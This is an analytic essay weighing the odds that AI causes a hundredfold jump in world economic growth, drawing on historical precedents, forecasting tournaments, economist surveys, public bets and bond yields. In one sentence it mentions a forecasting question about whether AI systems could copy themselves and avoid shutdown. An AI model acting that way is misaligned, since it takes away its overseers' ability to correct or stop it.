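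Expecting growth to stay near 3% also means extrapolating a pattern, one that covers about ten doublings of output and has only weak support from growth theory. Hanson grants in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but he finds it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

Yet the sceptic's rule would have worked well on almost every other occasion. Hanson himself names fire, writing, computers and plastics as great innovations that left the growth rate of their era unchanged. Two surprises in two million years show that an unexplained jump is possible, but they provide little evidence about how likely the next one is.

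### What counts against it

A forecaster can count two, three or four precedents, depending on judgment. Hanson suggests that, besides farming and industry, the start of human population growth and the start of brain growth in animals may have been transitions of the same kind, though he calls the earliest ones very speculative.

Hanson also drew the boundaries between eras after seeing where growth had changed. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post about how inventions tend to arrive, argued more generally that anyone free to choose the technology, the measure and the time window afterwards can find whatever pattern they want. The commenter was attacking claims that progress is smooth, but the objection applies equally to claims that it comes in jumps.

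The multiplier is even harder to defend, because nobody has proposed a reason why three such different changes should speed up growth by similar factors. Farming eased a limit on food, and industry replaced land and muscle with coal and machines. If AI causes the next transition, it will probably do so by shortening the time it takes to produce a worker.

In 1998, Hanson first extrapolated the pattern and also set out strict conditions that a technology must meet to cause very fast growth. He concluded that anyone who expects a particular technology to cause such growth should explain "in standard economic terminology" why it would meet those conditions. The two positions are compatible, because one can think that something will probably cause another jump and still doubt every candidate. But an advocate of AI who relies on the pattern for the size of the jump still needs to give the explanation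 Hanson asked for, because the pattern contains no information about AI.

### The 2008 debate over precedent

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated the limits of precedent in a series of blog posts in late 2008. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand each part precisely. For problems that closely resemble many earlier ones, such as how long a project will take, past results are a better guide than a detailed plan, since planners are too optimistic. But when the underlying causes change, he thought precedent also fails, because people argue over which past cases are similar. A forecaster can then only picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors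 one side.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the long, steady improvement of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, and they have always thought at about the same speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, however many decades the old trend had lasted. His view of intelligence let him say "Things should speed up here", but it did not let him predict a specific amount, such as a halving of the doubling time.

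A few days earlier, Hanson had described a precedent for technology that helps to improve itself. In the 1960s, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools to help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson explained that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed world growth.

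Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the sequence of growth modes stopped, or if the next mode was much faster or slower than the pattern implied. Even Hanson, the pattern's main advocate, put the chance of the series not continuing roughly as before at between a quarter and a half, which leaves at least even odds that it continues. He also said the two seemed to agree that long-term trends are "suggestive of future events, but not strongly so".

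Yudkowsky's method gives a reason to expect faster progress but doesn't show how much faster, and Hanson's gives no reason to trust its estimate of a 60- to 250-fold jump. If Yudkowsky is right that AI changes the causes of growth too much for precedent to apply, that estimate no longer holds, and growth could speed up fivefold or ten-thousandfold. Precedent cannot settle whether AI belongs in the same series as past jumps. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, and less about the technology itself, a description that fits this debate well.

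### Counting doublings or counting centuries

A forecaster who accepts the precedents can turn them into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in S out of T trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The added numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an event that has never happened still gets some probability.

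By Hanson's count, output or population has doubled 26 times since the first humans, and two of those doublings brought a transition to faster growth. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 3/28 chance, or about 11%, that the next doubling will bring another. If that chance stays fixed, the chance of at least one transition in four doublings is 36%. If the forecaster lowers it after each doubling without a transition, as the rule requires, the result is 35%. At 3% growth, four doublings take 94 years.

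Counting in centuries gives a very different answer. Two million years is 20,000 centuries, so two transitions in that time give a frequency of 0.01% per century. Laplace's rule gives 0.015%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, examine a related problem. Suppose that a region has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade, while one who treats it as ten trials gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the difference with a formula for the chance of no events:

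(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

Here T is the period already observed, t is the period ahead, and S is the number of past events. The answer is now the same whether time is measured in days or decades. But the formula cannot help someone choose between centuries and doublings of the economy as the measure of time. Switching between those is more than a change of units, because a doubling took about 900 years in the farming era and takes about 23 now.

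The next table applies the formula to the coming century, or to four doublings, which take about as long. The last row uses Hanson's doubling times to estimate how much people have produced in total.

| Clock | Past record | Chance of a transition |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the first humans | 2 in two million years | 0.015% |
| Years since farming began | 1 in 10,000 years, after farming itself | 2% |
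| Doublings of output | 2 in 26 doublings | 35% |
| Total output ever produced | 2 so far, with 13 times as much to come | over 99% |

Each clock depends on an assumption about what causes transitions. Counting years assumes that a century with a few thousand bands of foragers was as likely to produce a breakthrough as the present one. The dates make that hard to believe. If every century had been equally likely to bring a transition, the chance of both transitions falling in the last 10,000 of two million years would have been 1 in 40,000. Starting the clock at farming avoids this problem, but only by leaving out nearly all of the quiet period.

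Counting total output assumes that every unit of production is another chance to find a new growth mode. That would fit Hanson's view that innovations come mostly from people building and using things, but it fits the dates badly. On his figures, both transitions had begun by the time people had produced about 15% of all output so far, and no other transition has begun during the remaining 85%.

Counting in doublings fits best, because the transitions came after nine doublings and then after seven more. This measure assumes that proportional change is what matters, so going from 4 million people to 8 million gave as much opportunity as doubling today's world economy would. It also makes the forecast date depend on the growth rate, and at 2% a year, four doublings would take 140 years. The nine doublings of the hunting era come from two population figures, one of them very doubtful, so the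 good fit may be partly luck.

Hanson thinks the number of doublings suggests that a transition is overdue, since the industrial era has already gone through more of them than either of the other two eras did. Under Laplace's rule, however, every doubling without a transition is evidence that transitions are rare. "Overdue" makes sense only if something builds up during an era and eventually sets off the next one, and nobody has identified such a mechanism.

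These clocks count transitions of any size, so a fivefold speed-up would count as much as a 250-fold one. The forecaster must also estimate the chance that a transition would raise growth at least a hundredfold, using only the same two cases. On Hanson's figures, farming did so and industry did not, so Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance. On the lowest archaeological estimate for farming, neither did, and the rule gives 25%.

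Multiplying the two estimates gives a 9 to 17% chance of a hundredfold jump within four doublings, and well under 0.01% if one counts centuries since the first humans. The 9 to 17% range is probably too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that rules of this kind overestimate when there is little data, because the imaginary success affects the result so much, and here it is one of only three successes.

### Three doublings without a speed-up

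The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and its growth rate has fallen from more than 5% a year to about 3%. Some sceptics consider this slowdown the best evidence in the long-run record against another growth explosion. In De Long's estimates, which Hanson used, growth had usually been faster after the economy doubled three times than before. On this view, the world may already have passed its highest growth rate.

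The slowdown counts heavily against smooth acceleration, because three doublings of output should have roughly tripled the growth rate on the hyperbolic curve that Roodman fitted. It counts less against Hanson's model, in which growth stays steady for long periods between jumps. Several doublings without a speed-up are normal in that model, although a fall of two fifths in the growth rate is not.

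Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, suggests that the lack of acceleration over the last 200 years may be a "blip" that technology will end. He may be right, but this is an inside view, because it depends on technology restoring the old feedback between output and ideas. Someone who relies only on the historical pattern can't justify ignoring the last 200 years, which are its most recent and best-measured part.

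### Sudden jumps in single technologies

The world economy has had few transitions, so one can look for sudden jumps elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collects likely examples. For each trend, such as the longest bridge or the fastest Atlantic crossing, it extends past progress forward and measures how many years early each new record came.

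The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a century. Many of these came from patchy data. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that stood clearly outside the earlier trend, and about a third of the trends contained such a jump. These events include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the two early transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Because they looked for trends likely to contain jumps, their figures are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

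*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective list, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology. Twelve of them seemed to have had a big jump. The post assumes that closer study would confirm a third of those, and so estimates about a 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large, clear jump, and roughly a 0.1% chance each year. One person made these judgments from quick reading, though the yearly figure matches AI Impacts' own average.

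These jumps are sudden gains in level, whereas a hundredfold jump in growth is a change in the *rate* of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump in level. The table shows five changes in rate that AI Impacts measured.

| Trend | Earlier progress | Later progress | Speed-up |
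|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest artificial light | 0.5% a year | 90% a year | about 130 |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Warmest superconductor | 0.41°C a year | 5.7°C a year | 14 |
| Aircraft speed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |

A hundredfold rise in a growth rate has happened at least once outside Hanson's data. The intensity of the brightest lights kept growing at the new rate, on average, for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The other rows show that one speed-up is a poor guide to the size of another.

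Light intensity is a narrow measure, however, and narrow measures jump more often. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in single features of products, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 per trend in everything else. World output is the broadest measure, since it adds up every product. Hanson similarly argues in his magazine article that a better part usually improves a machine only slightly, so systems with more parts improve more smoothly, and the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. He takes the two transitions as evidence that something rare can override this tendency, but the technology trends contain no example of that happening.

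The history of ship sizes shows the risk of extrapolating an accelerating curve. The largest British warships grew along a roughly hyperbolic path that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. In the decade before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any earlier vessel. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

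AI Impacts did not count how many of the ten big jumps anyone had foreseen, but Grace's accounts contain some clues. People must have expected a transatlantic telegraph, because they had already tried and failed to lay the cable several times. Warm superconductors shocked physicists, who thought the accepted theory ruled them out. Nuclear weapons became thinkable only shortly before governments began building them.

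The intercontinental missile is the most useful case, because a forecaster could have worked out the size of the jump beforehand. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to cross an ocean. A simple calculation puts that speed at about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing, which is 70% of the speed the first missiles reached. Aircraft at the time flew at under 300 knots, by AI Impacts' figures. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving quickly could have predicted a jump of more than twentyfold in the speed of delivering a weapon, but not by extending the trend for aircraft.

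Nuclear weapons are similar. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* pointed out that early twentieth-century measurements of atomic masses, unlike the history of explosives, could have indicated how much energy was available. In both cases the number came from physics that people could test in advance, but Hanson's pattern has nothing equivalent behind it.

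### The fastest growth of any country

National economies provide many more cases than the world economy, and they can grow faster by bringing in technology, money and workers from abroad. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1980, a little over three times the present world rate.

The highest growth rates come from small countries that began to export oil. Guyana's output rose by more than 60% in 2022, about 16 times the present world rate. According to the World Bank, Equatorial Guinea's rose by about 150% in 1997, which is 31 times the world rate and a doubling time of nine months. At a hundred times the world rate, output would grow 19-fold in a year. Both countries had fewer than a million people, and foreign companies supplied most of the equipment. Growth fell back once the oil fields were running, so oil raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

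Even in the most favorable conditions, therefore, an economy of human workers has grown at less than a third of the rate a hundredfold jump would bring, and only for a single year. This is weaker evidence about an economy of machines, since no country has ever had one. It also suggests that a tenfold rise in the growth rate is physically possible, at least in a small place that the rest of the world can supply.

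### Who has to prove what

People often respond to predictions of this kind by saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky tries to make that reaction precise. He suggests that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it look very unlikely. For example, most founders who expect to build the next Google are wrong, so a new founder has to show why their case is different.

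Karnofsky gives a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and a randomly chosen one has at most a 0.1% chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century is clearly not a random one, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before. He still accepts a starting point about a hundred times lower than his estimate, so he has a real burden of proof.

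He finds that the burden of proof is lighter if we count from the start of AI research. An Open Philanthropy report that he summarises estimates the chance of human-level AI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had spent, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The best guess was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The field began in 1956, so the coming decades will add a lot to the attempts so far. The starting date does not change the estimate much, because most of the researchers and computing power in history are recent.

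Karnofsky considers the objection that the world doesn't change that fast, and finds it reasonable enough to make him doubt forecasts of transformative AI within 15 years. His main answer is that growth accelerated for a long time before the last two centuries. But he is defending growth of perhaps 100% a year or more, and a yearly doubling is only 23 times the present rate. His argument, if accepted in full, meets the burden of proof for that rate, but a hundredfold jump needs further evidence.

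AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a mechanism. It starts from the low rate of jumps across all technologies and asks whether each argument about AI justifies a higher one. In response to the argument that AI could improve itself, the researchers object that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything. They say that measurements showing an unusually fast and persistent loop would change their minds. Early measurements inside AI companies now suggest that the loop roughly doubles the pace of progress.

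### How a tested mechanism would move the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a given burden of proof requires. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and needs evidence with a ratio of 9 to reach an even chance. Someone who counts centuries and starts at 0.01% needs a ratio of about 10,000. Two people can therefore agree about a new piece of evidence and still disagree widely about the probability of a jump, because they measured time differently and so started from different probabilities.

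Evidence that growth will speed up may not help distinguish a tenfold rise from a hundredfold one. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a roughly tenfold rise this century, a 2% chance of a hundredfold rise, and a 78% chance of neither. AI then becomes able to do most human work, which the forecaster thinks was ten times as likely if either rise was coming as if neither was. Later, engineers build an industrial site that makes all its own equipment and doubles in under 12 weeks. The forecaster judges this 20 times as likely if a hundredfold rise is coming as in either other case.

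| Outcome this century | At the start | After AI can do most work | After industry copies itself in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78% | 26% | 12% |
| About tenfold | 20% | 67% | 29% |
| About hundredfold | 2% | 7% | 59% |

The first discovery more than triples the chance of a hundredfold jump, but a tenfold rise is still ten times as likely. Progress in AI software is this kind of evidence, because we would expect to see it with either outcome. The second discovery makes the hundredfold jump more likely than the tenfold rise, because it is direct evidence about how fast machines can reproduce.

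A good test must also be able to produce evidence against the jump. If highly automated factories still took a year to produce the equivalent of their own equipment, the forecaster should lower the estimated probability of a hundredfold jump but could leave that of a tenfold rise almost unchanged. Long before such factories affected world output, engineers could record how much of its own machinery an automated plant can make, how long that takes, and which parts it still has to buy.

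## What surveys, bets and market prices say

Forecasters have given probabilities for growth of 3% to 30% a year, but hardly anyone has asked them about a hundredfold jump in the growth rate, so we have to infer their views on it. After such a jump, world output would grow 19-fold in a year, which is also growth of more than 15%. A forecaster who gives a 2.5% chance to 15% growth before some date therefore can't consistently give a hundredfold jump more than 2.5% before the same date. We can only guess how far below 2.5% their estimate would be.

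### A tournament that left the two sides further apart

The longest-range forecasts come from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. As a continuous rate, that is a little under five times today's growth.

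Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. To help the two groups learn from each other, the organisers required participants to explain their reasoning and read the other group's. They also rewarded participants for predicting the other group's answers, which is hard without knowing its best arguments. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts' was still 25%.

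The median superforecaster's probability fell from 5% to 2.5%, or from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 1 to 39. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is about twice as likely if no such growth is coming as if it is would produce that drop. To move from 5% to the experts' 25%, the same person would have needed evidence about six times as likely if such growth is coming as if it is not.

These small percentages are rough. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of such growth by 2070 and experts gave 16%, as reported in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. The superforecasters' figure for 2070 is higher than their figure for 2100, which would be inconsistent if one person gave both, since anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. Fewer people may have answered the later survey, or they may have thought about it differently. Either way, "2.5%"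 is best read as "a few percent". Superforecasters in that survey also gave a 13% chance that, by 2070, cheap AI would be able to replace human labor entirely or have a comparably profound effect.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The Institute then gave a smaller group more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in spring 2023. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group 31. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. They did not debate economic growth, so the study bears on growth only by analogy.

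Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly changed. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would by then outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

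Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The near-term economic effects of AI did not look like a strong test either. Sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried group gave such arguments more weight.

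The Asterisk essay attributes the deadlock to weak arguments. (Its author is probably Matt Clancy, the sceptic in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth, because he calls himself a sceptic and took part in that debate.) Clancy's example is Jones and Tonetti's model of automation, in which growth rises without limit under some assumptions and stays ordinary under others, so readers can finish the paper still trusting the assumptions they started with. When new evidence is weak, people rightly stay near their starting beliefs, and Clancy thinks those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

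Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement in the tournament's forecasts puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. A wrong forecast about 2100 will not embarrass a forecaster any time soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

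Clancy's explanation probably accounts for much of the deadlock, since formal growth models do depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. But it cannot account for all of it, because a careful person's opinion is itself evidence. A sceptic who considered the AI experts equally well informed should have moved some way towards 25% even after finding none of their arguments convincing, but the superforecasters moved away from it.

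### What economists expect from very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* separates beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked about the American economy and described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030.

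The average economist gave a 47% chance to the "moderate" level, at which AI does coding jobs that take a person five days and robots wash dishes as fast as people. The average economist gave 14% to the "rapid" level, at which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and does research in months or days that used to take years. Robots at this level can work in any home or factory.

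Even so, the median forecast for growth was 2.5% a year, against the 1.7% to 2% that government agencies and private forecasters usually assume. When the researchers asked economists to suppose that the rapid level had arrived, their median forecast rose to only 3.5%. That extra point would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. The economists thought growth in 2050 had an 80% chance of falling between 1% and 7%.

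Taken at face value, a 14% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance of growth above 7% if it happens give about a 1.4% chance of both. The possibility of rapid progress after 2030 would raise the chance of such growth. Growth of 7% would be about three and a half times the usual American rate.

Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. The economists expected AI to help some industries much more than others, with people holding back the rest. Power stations, data centers and robot factories take years to build. They also expected an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and political instability to slow growth. Several pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. A few considered outcomes outside the usual range, such as war, social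 collapse, or so many people leaving work that measured output falls.

The fifth of respondents who forecast the fastest growth, by contrast, expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything that might slow growth. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, for example if much of the expansion took place in space.

Most of these objections are about delay, so they are more convincing for 2030 than for 2050, twenty years after machines have supposedly learned to do most work. Part of the gap between economists and growth theorists may come from how the survey defined the rapid level, which counted a capability if an AI system could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. In models of explosive growth, machine workers have to be much cheaper than people and quick to build, so that their number can multiply. An economist could accept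 the survey's scenario in full and still picture a modest number of expensive machines.

The working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, finds that most of the experts' disagreement about growth concerns what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how fast AI will improve. Cunningham had argued that the speed of improvement was the main source of disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same split as the working paper in their study of catastrophe.

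An economist whose median forecast is 2.5% may still think extreme growth is possible. Suppose an economist is 99% sure of 2.5% growth in some future year and gives a 1% chance to a hundredfold rate, or 1,800%. The median forecast is still 2.5%, while the average is above 20%. The survey's ranges suggest that few economists think this way, but an 80% range excludes the top and bottom tenths of the probability, and a hundredfold jump would fall in the top tenth.

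Surveys with vaguer questions are even less help. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would cause "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in America and Western Europe over ten years. An economist might well call one extra percentage point substantial, since it would raise American growth per person by half. Chad Syverson expected substantial gains, which early statistics might understate, and Daron Acemoglu wrote of "huge uncertainty". Asking about a longer period does not produce higher forecasts. *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes a Stanford seminar where Tamay Besiroglu reported that leading growth economists expected about 2% a year over the whole century, mostly within a range of 1% to 4%.

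### The forecasts that AI insiders publish

People who build AI often forecast much higher growth, and Moll and Imas collect several examples. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could see 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in a year sometime in the 2030s. Even that growth rate is less than a quarter of what a hundredfold jump would require.

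The divide between "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists" is less clear than it looks in Cunningham's chart of the forecasts he compiled. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose 18% is one of the highest figures on the list, are economists. In the 2026 survey, staff of AI companies gave the same median as everyone else, 2.5%, and opinions differed more within each group than between groups. The best-known insiders are therefore a poor guide to what their colleagues expect, or at least those colleagues who answer surveys.

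According to Moll and Imas, growth in Anthropic's published economic scenarios reaches double digits only in the "extreme" one and stays well below 10% in the "modest" and "substantial" ones. Amodei's 10 to 15% is therefore close to the top of the range the company modelled.

Moll and Imas suspect that insiders generalise from their surroundings, where everything is speeding up. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth theory. Insiders' one real advantage is that they learn early what AI can do, which would matter more if the dispute were mainly about AI's abilities.

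### Bets on explosive growth

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. Only humans count as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. Growth of 15% would be about seven times the usual American rate per person.

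In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made similar bets with Ted Sanders and the economist Bryan Caplan, who sets out both in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins both if world output in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%. He also wins the bet with Sanders if world energy use exceeds its own previous peak by that much, which protects him if statisticians fail to measure the growth in output. Sanders risks $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, and Caplan risks $2,000 against Barnett's $500. All the stakes are invested in American shares until the bets settle.

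Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thinks hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones, stand in the way. He asks how output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. But Barnett needs growth of only 30%, and slow permits are a weaker objection to that.

All these bets are at 4 to 1. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even if

4 × p = 1 × (1 − p)

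where p is the chance of winning, which gives p = 20%. It is tempting to conclude that the bettors put the chance of explosive growth at 20%. In fact nobody need believe that number. MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is below. Sanders had co-written an essay in 2023 putting the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, and he could get that bet at 20% only because Barnett's estimate was much higher.

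The value of money also distorts the odds. If everyone becomes much richer, a dollar matters less, so winning a bet on fast growth pays out exactly when the winner least needs it. Let m be the value of a dollar after fast growth compared with its value in an ordinary year. The break-even chance becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 4m)

The next table assumes that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, that the bettors' incomes grow with output, and that the bet settles after one year of fast growth.

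| Growth in the winning year | Value of a dollar (m) | Chance at which a 4 to 1 bet breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.87 | 22% |
| 30% | 0.77 | 25% |
| A hundredfold rate (19-fold output) | 0.05 | 83% |

The correction is small for the bets people have actually made, but it would be enormous for a bet on a hundredfold jump. A person who thought the jump more likely than not could still sensibly bet against it at these odds, because the lost money would matter so little in a world 19 times as rich. Barnett's bets reduce the problem by paying in shares, which might rise along with output. MacAskill's payments rise only with consumer prices, though his winnings would go to a charity.

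Smaller factors also distort the bets. MacAskill and Moll's group holds no money in escrow and relies on everyone's reputation to ensure payment. Someone who expects AI to kill people as well as enrich them has less reason to bet, because they may not live to collect. The people involved also enjoy the publicity.

The probabilities are hard to compare directly because their deadlines differ so much. The table below spreads each probability evenly over the years it covers, which is unrealistic but makes them easier to compare.

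| Forecast or bet | Growth in a single year | Deadline | Probability | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | World, 15% | 2100 | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| AI experts, 2022 | World, 15% | 2100 | 25% | 0.4% |
| Barnett's bets, 2023 | World, 30% | End of 2042 | 20% (break-even) | 1.1% |
| MacAskill's side against Moll's, 2026 | America, 15% per person | End of 2033 | 20% (break-even) | 3% |

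MacAskill's side has therefore bet on a yearly chance about eight times the median AI expert's estimate and nearly a hundred times the median superforecaster's. This is partly because they made the bet four years after those forecasts, following rapid progress in AI. The five people involved also have strong opinions and don't represent any wider group.

### What interest rates can reveal

Someone sure of a hundredfold jump would do better to borrow for 30 years than to bet, spending the money now and repaying it out of a much higher income. If many people did this, interest rates would rise. Hanson's equation linking investors' returns to growth, with the values he used for 1995, implies that lenders would demand a return of about 29% a year if 30% growth per person were certain, and around 300% if a hundredfold jump were certain.

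Long-term interest rates are nowhere near such levels, so investors are not *certain* of explosive growth. They could still think it fairly likely, because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. If a dollar's value falls in proportion to how rich people are, a future in which everyone is dozens of times richer adds almost nothing to what a bond is worth today. A chance q of such a future therefore lowers the bond's price by about the fraction q. Spread over a term of T years, that raises the yearly yield by roughly

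−ln(1 − q) / T

The table gives the rise for a 30-year bond, in percentage points.

| Chance of explosive growth | 30% growth in the last 15 years of the term | Hundredfold rate in the last 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The two right-hand columns are almost identical because once people are 38 times as rich as they would otherwise have been, making them 360 times as rich barely affects what they will pay for a bond. Interest rates could therefore show that investors expect explosive growth, but not whether they expect the growth rate to rise tenfold or a hundredfold. A 5% chance of either would also be undetectable, because it would change long-term yields by only 0.17 points, and they often move that much within weeks for other reasons.

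The best-known case from market prices is *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish. It argues that low long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) showed that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so either expectation would push real rates up. The paper also finds that real rates have tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

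The real yield on 30-year inflation-linked American government bonds rose from slightly below zero at the end of 2021 to around 2.5% in late 2025. Most of the increase came in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. By the formula above, AI alone could explain so large a rise only if investors had come to see explosive growth as more likely than not.

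Reactions to particular events are easier to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, that means investors had lowered their estimate of future growth, or of the chance of extreme abundance or disaster. The new AI models might have fallen short of what investors had hoped or feared.

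Yields could also fall because investors expect the gains to go to other people. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent thought that after rapid AI progress the richest tenth of Americans would own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. Workers who fear for their wages have a reason to save more, and their saving pushes interest rates down even if total output is about to grow quickly. The simple equation leaves out this effect because it assumes everyone shares in the growth.

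Share prices are no clearer a guide to future growth. Peter Klenow, explaining his answer to the Kent Clark Center's question about faster growth, wrote that "the stock market seems to think so". But shares in AI companies can also rise because investors expect those companies to take business from others, with little change in total output. And if explosive growth raised interest rates, future profits would be worth less today, which would hold share prices down.

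### Whether forecasters' errors about AI carry over to growth

AI has improved much faster than most forecasters expected. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four tests of AI ability, and specialists had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by 2025.

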